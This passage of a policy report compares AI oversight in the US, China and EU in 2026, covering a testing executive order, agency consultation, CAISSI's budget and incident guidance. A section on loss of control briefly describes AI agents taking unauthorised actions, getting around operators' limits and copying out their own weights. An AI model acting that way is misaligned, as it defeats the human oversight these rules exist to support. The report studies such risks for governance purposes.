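
Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that outside adviser David Sacks, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg and xAI head Elon Musk had spoken to the president since Wednesday night. An official complained that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory.

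President Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which includes the full draft, also mentions that some reports blamed the cancellation on chief executives who couldn't attend and planned to send more junior colleagues.

Others had pushed the opposite way. Days before the ceremony, Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to require tests of advanced models. Inside the administration, a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted him to sign.

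The White House had a text ready to sign, but the president dropped it after hearing from people outside the government. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk weren't taking part in a consultation between agencies. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute much of the problem to the lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements. In their view, the order needed more structured consultation, because a phone call could undo whatever the agencies had agreed.

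Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, quickly revived the order with Bessent and Cairncross despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. White House staff, Sacks and the president discussed it on Monday 1 June. Some industry sources thought negotiations were still under way the next morning, hours before the president signed it in private.

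### What changed in twelve days

Very little of the text changed between the May draft and the signed order in the Federal Register.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce's place among the officials to consult | The director of NIST | The Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of NIST |
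| Who decides which models count as covered | The NSA's director | No change |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | No change |
| Clause against using section 3 to create a licence requirement | Included | Same wording |
| Time to create the tests and the access scheme | 60 days | No change |
| Consequences if a model does badly in the tests | None specified | No change |

The other edits were tidying. For example, the draft had a list with two items numbered (ii), and the signed order corrects it.

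Some press accounts make the difference sound larger. The Record describes the 90 days as "previously mandated", but the draft scheme was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The source also said Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But both features were already in the draft that Sacks helped to stop. He may have won them earlier, or the source may have given him too much credit.

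Baasch was an official commenting from inside the government. If he helped add the clause, this limit on the order came at least partly from internal review. But he worked for the White House, so it would be hard to attribute the limit to a rival agency.

The lobbying firm BGR counts the addition of the Commerce Secretary as the second notable change. Nobody has reported who asked for it. Commerce had a motive, since it had just spent a month defending its role, and a cabinet secretary is harder to ignore than the head of an institute. But the change could also be a lawyer's correction for consistency, because the draft already named the Secretary of War "through" the NSA's director and the Secretary of Homeland Security "through" CISA's, but named NIST's director without a secretary. Given the other tidying, this explanation is at least as likely. Under either explanation, the change doesn't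 make the tests stricter or looser.

### Who wanted 30 days

The evidence about the access period is much better. BGR and The Record both reported that some in the industry had pressed for 14 days. Axios' source said that Sacks secured the cut from 90 days to 30. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported that Sacks praised the cut for letting AI companies take part without delaying new models. The industry figures who wanted 14 days got 60 of the 76 days they had hoped to remove from the draft, or about 79%.

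No account names an agency that asked for the cut, and the best available explanation is that industry and a political adviser wanted it.

Consultation may not have made the order much weaker. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, considers the signed order "substantially the same" as earlier drafts. In his view, Sacks succeeded in delaying the order but ultimately lost because the president signed nearly the same document. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also describe the signed and earlier texts as nearly identical.

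They're right about the wording, but the access period is one of the few numbers in the order that affect a developer's plans. A 90-day wait is a serious delay in a market where, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out, companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and the government had used the full 90 days, its testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day period. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that Commerce's centre had the resources for the longer queue.

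So the shorter period may have reduced safety less than one would expect from the numbers, except where a test takes more than a month. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the cut is probably a good change for a voluntary scheme.

Critics of the signed order mostly objected to things that were already in the draft. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, a complaint that applied equally to the draft. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, worried that officials could use the order's open-ended terms, which were also in the draft, to gain more control over AI development.

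### The August framework

The order left most practical details to the unpublished framework. Outsiders know about the framework only from people who attended or heard about a briefing for companies on 4 August.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download and modify an open one. Three people familiar with the policy also said it exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

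The order refers simply to "AI models", so the framework seems to narrow it. There is a practical case for exempting open models, which have generally been less capable than the best American closed ones. Chinese laboratories, which make many of the leading open models, would also be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Chinese open models keep coming uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Testing before release also matters more for an open model, because its developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

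It isn't known who asked for the exemption. Nvidia, a major American developer of open models, had an obvious interest in it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the president the week before the briefing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. But Mitchell doesn't report that they discussed the exemption, and Nvidia had many other matters to raise. The exemption may not help such companies much. Some people told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models because the government had approved them. Officials also told companies that they might extend the framework to open models later.

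Some of the reported terms are more detailed than the order and could improve safety. They require developers or officials to keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, which would limit companies' internal use of a powerful model before the government has examined it. The word could also mean government employees, since the order requires officials to protect developers' secrets from insiders. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct without the text.

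Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This makes the government less likely to test a weaker version than the public gets, but it leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

The framework apparently doesn't put one agency in charge. Axios reported that various administration officials will conduct the reviews. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If that's right, Commerce gained influence at each stage. The May draft only required others to consult the head of one of Commerce's institutes, the June order named the commerce secretary, and by August the secretary was one of three leaders.

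Commerce's testers may have lost influence even as the department gained it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, defends the department's testing centre as a trusted resource for AI companies and cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined the centre in.

Disagreement between agencies could explain the vague definitions, but some people familiar with the briefing told Mitchell that the framework gave little guidance because officials meant to revise it as the technology developed. Defenders of the secrecy gave the same reason, along with national security, for not publishing the framework. Chilson accepted that officials might need to classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked.

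Secrecy can make the framework less effective even if its terms are strict. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that weren't at the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the text.

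A weak text may still give developers less freedom than it seems to. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly argued in 高's article that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company has no real room to refuse.

### China's draft and what seven agencies made of it

In China, other agencies had to sign the final text along with the main regulator. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It accepted public comments until 10 May. On 13 July, 93 days after the draft, the CAC and six other bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August.

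The other six agencies were the economic planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Because all seven issued the measures, the arrangement was closer to concurrence than to consultation.

| Subject | April draft | July text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing generative AI products and using them to serve the public in China | Only services to the public in China, with an explicit exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public | Narrower |
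| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability | Weaker |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Weaker |
| Security assessment | Required before any generative AI product serves the public | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people | Narrower |
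| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such clause | Weaker, though other laws still require real names for many online services |
| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must act promptly, correct the problem and report it to the authorities | Mixed |
| Overuse | Providers must protect all users from excessive reliance | Providers must protect minors | Narrower |
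| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches that other laws don't cover | No separate fine, but authorities can suspend the service | Weaker |
| Foreign services | No specific power to block them | The CAC can have other bodies block services that break the rules | Stricter |

Most of the changes made the measures milder. Some of the original duties were probably impossible, since no developer in 2023 could guarantee that a chatbot's answers were true. Replacing an impossible duty with a feasible one may not have reduced safety. The narrower scope more clearly weakened the measures because it exempts work inside laboratories and companies, where a powerful model can cause harm before the public sees it.

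The other agencies' participation probably explains some of this. The July text has new articles that encourage companies to develop chips and share computing power, which an economic planning commission or an industry ministry would want. It also requires regulators to balance development with security. A cyberspace regulator working alone would have had less reason to add these provisions.

But there are two other good explanations. Companies and scholars could comment on the April draft, and AI developers had good reason to object to the duty to guarantee accuracy. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft came out, the Communist Party's Politburo also called for more attention to the development of general AI as well as to its risks. The CAC could hardly have ignored that, even if no other agency had needed to sign. The seven agencies haven't published their comments to one another, so we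 can't tell which of these causes led to each edit.

The measures also became more demanding in practice than their wording suggests. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical requirements for the vague duties. It listed 31 safety risks, and providers were to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In sample checks, at least 90% of a model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A revised version became a recommended national standard in November 2025. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the CAC.

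Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content under measures that the CAC issued with three other bodies. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI safety supervision for the first time. The regulator later used standards and registration to restore much of the strictness lost between the two 2023 texts, so comparing only those texts would overstate how much consultation weakened China's rules. But much of that effort concerns political content, so stricter rules don't always mean more protection from the dangers that American testers look for.

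### What the leaked Omnibus shows

There is less evidence from Europe. The Commission adopted its Digital Omnibus proposals, which covered data protection as well as the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Drafts had leaked to the press about two weeks earlier.

One leaked clause would have limited the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveals facts such as someone's health or sexual orientation. AI companies could then have more freely used data from which such facts can only be inferred. The adopted proposal dropped this change to the definition. According to news reports, the leaked AI text would also have delayed fines under the AI Act's transparency rules until August 2027. The adopted version instead gave providers of generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output as artificial.

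Both edits made the proposal more protective, which shows that late changes don't always weaken a text, although the proposal still postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The Commission's justice department, which is responsible for the GDPR, had a clear reason to object to the first clause. But privacy campaigners and members of the European Parliament also publicly attacked the leaked drafts during the same two weeks. The Commission hasn't published its departments' replies to the inter-service consultation, so the pressure to keep protections for sensitive data could have come from inside or outside the Commission.

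### When consulted agencies ask for more protection

Research on American dams gives a clearer example of consultation strengthening protection. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, DeShazo and Freeman (2005) studied how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower projects. FERC had traditionally prioritized power, but in 1986 Congress told it to give the environment equal consideration and to take formal account of recommendations from fish and wildlife agencies.

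DeShazo and Freeman studied FERC's licensing around this change in the law, through which Congress had in effect recruited other agencies to put pressure on FERC. They found that the consulted agencies acted much like lobbyists, pressing FERC to attend to a goal it would otherwise have neglected, and that FERC became more responsive to environmental concerns.

There are two reasons for caution about applying this to AI. First, the 1986 law changed FERC's own duties as well as its relations with other agencies, so some of the improvement might have happened without much lobbying. Second, the consulted agencies had unusual influence because FERC must publish findings if it rejects their recommendations. Executive Order 14409 has no such requirement. If it did, Commerce could recommend a longer testing period for one kind of model, and the three lead departments would have to accept the recommendation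 or explain publicly why it was wrong.

Haeder and Yackee's finding about business lobbying during White House review seems to point the other way, but it concerns only whether rules changed during review. The review office's records, which they used, don't show whether a change made a rule stricter or milder, or whether it came from an agency, the White House or a lobbyist's suggestion. A business might even have wanted a clearer or tougher rule for its rivals.

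The two studies are compatible because they looked at different participants. DeShazo and Freeman studied agencies whose mission was to protect something, and Haeder and Yackee studied outsiders who used a review to make their case. In the spring of 2026, the outsiders didn't need the review because Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk could speak to the president directly.

### Which changes came from consultation

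As far as anyone has reported, consultation between agencies didn't cause the largest known dilution of the American order, the cut from 90 days to 30. Consultation may have led to the addition of the Commerce Secretary, but that had no direct effect on safety. The disappearance of the proposed intelligence centre is the most plausible case of one agency blocking another, and people who distrust spy agencies would call that an improvement. It isn't known who wrote the exemption for open models.

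China is the strongest evidence for the view that adding agencies makes rules milder. Several of the July edits match the interests of the agencies that joined, which had to agree to the text. But consultation was probably one of several causes, because the party leadership had already asked for more emphasis on development.

These texts are few, and leaks are a biased sample. People tend to leak drafts when they are losing an argument or want to start one, so quiet compromises between departments are underrepresented. If the earlier, stronger American draft that The Next Web described did exist, its disappearance would matter more than anything that happened after 21 May, and agencies could well have been responsible for it.

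Still, the evidence fits the more specific claim that consulted agencies pull a text towards their own missions. Wildlife agencies asked for more protection from dams, while Chinese economic ministries probably asked for less protective AI rules. For section 3 of the American order, the agencies guaranteed a say mostly dealt with finance, cyber defence, intelligence and technical standards. The drafters didn't have to consult the Energy Department, and the tests they ordered cover only cyber capabilities.

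## Does divided responsibility leave risks without an owner?

A risk has no owner only when no government body has both the duty and the means to act on it. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to test models for cyber capabilities but not for their usefulness in making biological weapons. Another agency may be working on biological risk under different instructions, so the omission doesn't prove that the risk has no owner.

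Imagining one change at a time helps identify the cause of a gap. If merging the agencies would close the gap, their division is probably the cause. If the merged agency still couldn't make a developer hand over a model, the cause is a lack of legal power. If it had that power but too few people to use it, the cause is a lack of funding.

| Risk | EU body responsible | Its powers and means | US body responsible | Its powers and means |
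|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AI Office for the model, national cyber agencies for the attack | The AI Office can demand access and fine the developer, but has a small technical staff | NSA for testing models, CISA for protecting infrastructure | The NSA has deep expertise but only voluntary access, and CISA has lost almost a third of its staff |
| Biological weapons | AI Office | The same legal powers, with some expertise bought from outside | CAISSI, with help from the Energy Department | Voluntary agreements and about $10 million a year |
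| Loss of human control over a model | AI Office | The same legal powers, and developers must report serious incidents | None by law, though CAISSI, the NSA and CISA have written guidance | Advice only |
| Harm from systems built on a model | National market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | Orders and fines, where a state has set up its authority | FTC, sectoral regulators and the states | Lawsuits and penalties, mostly after the harm |

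In the EU, the AI Office is responsible for the model in the first three rows. The 2025 code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess the risks of cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each of these risks therefore has an owner, even though responsibility is divided between Commission departments. The AI Office's weakness is its small staff. The Commission tried to buy some of the missing expertise through a 2025 tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million.

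### Cyber attack: clear duties, fewer people

The NSA and CISA both have clear duties on cyber attacks, but CISA is short of staff. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. The acting director planned to hire 300, which would replace fewer than a third of them. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job. Moving CISA into the NSA wouldn't bring those employees back, so this part of the problem comes from staffing decisions rather than from divided responsibility.

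Another weakness is that the government never sees some models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and didn't face export controls. The institute wants developers to disclose any system at or above their own most advanced level, whatever its stage of development. Merging the agencies into one wouldn't close the loophole under a voluntary scheme. Closing it would take a legal duty to disclose, which probably means an act of Congress.

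The missing link between the NSA's tests and Commerce's export powers looks more like a result of divided responsibility. A single agency with both jobs wouldn't have to rely on another to pass on the results, though its own offices could still fail to share them.

### Biological weapons: a duty without a law behind it

Commerce's testing centre has the clearest assignment on biological weapons. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it in June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* put it in charge of unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre was also to work with the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Several of them already had members on its TRAINS task force (Testing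 Risks of AI for National Security). The centre therefore has the job of bringing cyber and biological expertise together.

But this duty rests on a departmental announcement, which a later secretary could replace, and developers take part by agreement. The NSA's threshold for covered models also omits biology.

Divided responsibility doesn't explain this gap very well. The president could add biological tests to the order by rewriting one paragraph, without changing how the agencies divide responsibility. Drafters who didn't have to consult the Energy Department were perhaps more likely to leave biology out, but the main reason for the omission seems to be that Mythos had raised alarm about hacking.

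Money would still be a problem if the order did cover biology. What testers want to know is the "uplift", or how much better people do with a model's help than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discuss the difficulties of measuring this with randomised trials. Suppose 200 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, and a random half of them can use the model. If 25 of those 100 succeed, compared with 10 of the others, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The margin of error is:

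1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The true uplift could then plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. With 20 volunteers instead of 200, the margin of error would be about 33 points, and testers would learn almost nothing from the trial. A proper trial needs many volunteers and a supervised laboratory, which are hard to provide on a small budget.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

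The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, according to The Daily Signal. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed the following year to let it test their models. When Lutnick reorganised the centre, he kept its testing role, removed "safety" from its name and gave it the extra job of guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

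In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, and Chris Fall took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

In May the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan, Axios reported. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that after the announcement disappeared from the website, neither the White House nor Commerce would say on the record whether the programme was continuing.

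The June order doesn't name the centre, though the centre can still contribute through its parent institute, NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. If they're right, the order created a second set of cyber testers but added nobody to test for biological risks.

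Ten days after the order, Commerce sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The centre seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its findings had little influence on the decision. This is hard to explain by the division between agencies, because the testers and the export-control bureau already worked for the same commerce secretary. Transformer's explanation is that nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

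Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. The centre, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent director in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

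The same story reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's. Transformer reports about $15 million for the year, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says the British institute gets almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

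The difference may show in the results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported some privately, but it has less than a third of the British institute's staff. In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. Neither proposal would require developers to submit their models for government testing, so the centre could hire more testers without gaining more access to models.

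### Did the centre really stop publishing?

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo. Later that month, Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible.

The halt wasn't complete. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report, the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

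Khanna made a narrower complaint, writing that the centre's latest reviews of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the president's action plan required it to study both.

ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Sixteen days later, NIST released a CAISSI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February.

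The two reports are consistent if the halt applies to reviews of particular models and not to guidance on how to test them. The November draft is testing guidance, as was NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March. So "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The missing reviews still matter, because a university laboratory can learn from the draft how the centre thinks people should measure uplift, but not how much uplift the centre measured in a new American model.

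The original reason for the pause has also weakened. Officials said in August that they had finished the testing framework, yet the reviews apparently hadn't resumed three months later.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

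In the November story, two former officials instead described a recent request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. They may have been talking about the same change.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The letter to Anthropic in June supports the second view, since the centre was inside Commerce at the time and its test results made little difference. An official who works for Kratsios or Cairncross may at least be present when someone proposes another such letter.

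The first view has firmer evidence so far. Cairncross, one of the centre's new supervisors, was among the officials who ordered it to stop publishing. Greater influence is still mostly a prediction, and the centre could gain influence while losing independence. If it published a critical review of a model from a company the president likes, that would be good evidence that the critics were too pessimistic.

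The arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose the centre misses a biological danger because a White House adviser told it to concentrate on hacking. Lutnick could say he hadn't given the instruction, and the adviser could say the centre belongs to Commerce.

### Loss of control: three authors and no duty to report

In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued guidance for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions it wasn't told to take and gets around its operator's limits, as well as near misses. One of its ten practices is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary.

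The NSA and CAISSI had been on opposite sides of the spring's dispute over who should test models, but they still agreed on a text with CISA, so divided responsibility didn't leave this risk without guidance. None of the three agencies has the power to make a company report an incident, and merging them wouldn't create that power.

Responsibility is also unclear among the companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News reported that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor them.

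In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice gives them five days to make a first report on a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios in June that the AI Act already covers agents and doesn't need updating for them. But the binding duty mainly covers incidents that cause serious harm, so the voluntary American guidance goes further on near misses.

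### Complaints about everyday AI systems

Divided responsibility leaves a clearer gap when the harm comes from an AI system built on a model. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its own authorities.

| Member state | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Passed a law naming its authorities | May 2025, in force on the deadline |
| Ireland | Announced a list of fifteen authorities | September 2025 |
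| Italy | Named its authorities in Law 132, which gives market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency | In force on 10 October 2025, 69 days after the deadline |
| Germany | The cabinet approved a bill giving most of the work to the federal network regulator | February 2026, six months after the deadline |

These four states show how unevenly the Union started, though they are only four of the 27. Even a full count could mislead. The Commission must publish a list of national contact points, but a listed authority may still lack inspectors or the power under national law to fine anyone.

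Suppose an employer uses software to read its workers' emotions from their faces, which the AI Act has banned in most workplaces since February 2025. Article 85 lets a worker complain to the market surveillance authority. If the state hasn't set one up, the ban still applies, but nobody there can enforce it under the Act. The AI Office generally can't take over, because it can supervise only certain systems. The worker could still go to court or to the data protection authority, which might well act. The Commission could sue the state for failing to appoint a market surveillance authority, but that can take years.

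Since the Digital Omnibus, equality bodies have had to request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, so without one they couldn't request them that way either. There would also be no one to send the AI Office the reasoned request that would start the four-month period in the earlier example of the recruitment tool.

Incident reporting is less urgent for now because the main rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027, which gives states without an authority some time to appoint one. Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority in the state where it happened. If that state still has no authority once the rules apply, the maker would have nobody to report to, unless the AI Office supervises its system.

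A single European authority would close this gap, and the Omnibus has already created one for some systems. Division is therefore the main cause here, although a state that named an authority without funding it would have much the same problem.

In the United States, a person harmed by a recruitment tool has no single AI authority to complain to either. Existing discrimination law applies, the FTC can sue a company that lied about its product, and some states have their own AI laws. The federal government has been trying to limit those state laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode those laws without giving a federal body the same duties, people in those states would lose a regulator.

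## Does stronger central coordination solve the problem?

Some gaps in AI oversight come from missing laws or money, and better coordination between agencies can't fill those. Other gaps arise because one agency doesn't share what it knows, or because two agencies work toward conflicting goals. A coordinator close to the president or prime minister might deal with these without merging the agencies.

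### Coordinating agencies instead of merging them

Freeman and Rossi argue that coordinating agencies that share powers is often a better remedy than merging them. Congress rarely agrees to a merger. Even when it does, the new agency may lose the separate expertise that made the old ones useful, and its offices can keep disagreeing in private. When 22 agencies became the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, dozens of congressional committees kept a share of the oversight because none wanted to give it up.

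Coordination can also improve the guidance. Agencies that have to agree on a text must show each other their data and defend their assumptions, and a company finds it harder to play one agency off against another. But coordination takes staff time, and somebody has to keep it going once the original enthusiasm fades.

| Tool | How it works | Main cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation duty | One agency must ask another before it acts | Waiting time, and sometimes a veto in practice | The NSA's director consults CISA and others about which models are covered |
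| Interagency agreement | Agencies write down who will do what and what they will share | Courts rarely enforce it, and it can go out of date unnoticed | A 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments to test advanced models together |
| Joint rule | Agencies issue one text together | Each partner can refuse to sign | No binding American rule for frontier models, though three agencies jointly issued the October guidance on incidents |
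| Central review | A White House office circulates drafts and settles disputes | Delay, and an opening for political pressure | A general Commerce rule on exporting models would need it, but a letter to one company doesn't |

The best-known joint rule covered cars. By 2009 the EPA could regulate their greenhouse gases, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards. Since a car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, separate rules could have given manufacturers different targets for the same engine. President Obama announced a joint programme in May 2009, and the agencies issued their rule less than eleven months later. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards, so manufacturers could plan for one national market.

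Joint rulemaking can also weaken protection. In 2020, under President Trump, the same two agencies jointly issued a rule that loosened the standards for later cars. A joint rule makes agencies consistent, but its effect on safety depends on what they agree on. The joint text on generative AI issued by China's seven regulators was also mostly milder than the first draft.

An interagency agreement would be cheaper and would not need a new law. The NSA could commit to telling Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, about a serious finding within two days, and in return BIS could promise to consult the NSA before sending a developer a letter. This could supply the missing link between the NSA's tests and Commerce's export powers. But the agreement might fail when it was most needed, because the NSA could decide that a finding was too secret to share and BIS could not make it do so.

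Freeman and Rossi think the president is often best placed to make agencies use these coordination tools. An agency that coordinates bears much of the burden, while other agencies and the public get much of the benefit, so it may not coordinate unless the president pushes it to.

### Two offices competing for one policy

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration appeared to need such a push. Curi reported from a G20 summit in North Carolina in early September that Commerce and the White House science office were competing for influence over AI policy. Commerce had the power because it controlled both BIS and the testing centre. A person familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers".

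Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed to divide the summit between them. Kratsios led the first day's programme and interviewed Elon Musk by video. Lutnick took the second day and made a point of saying that his guests had come in person. One source said Musk would have travelled to the summit if the two offices had coordinated better, while another said Musk's team had always preferred video. Kratsios also brought up data centres, which officials had reportedly planned to avoid.

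A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news" and said the two offices were leading the summit together. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team." The evidence for a rivalry comes mostly from unnamed people, and quarrels over who would interview Musk don't show that any safety guidance was late or weak. Still, the administration hadn't yet settled two larger questions, whether to create a FINRA-like body and what should replace President Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips and models. Rivalry may have slowed those decisions, but both were also difficult and disputed on their merits.

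Merging the two offices would make little sense, because one advises the president and the other runs programmes under statutes. They needed someone to decide between them, and for most of 2026 that person was Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over eight months, coordinating the departments and agencies that worked on AI.

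### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the work of the whole federal government. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would answer to the president and Wiles. It would also be the government's contact point for AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

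Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

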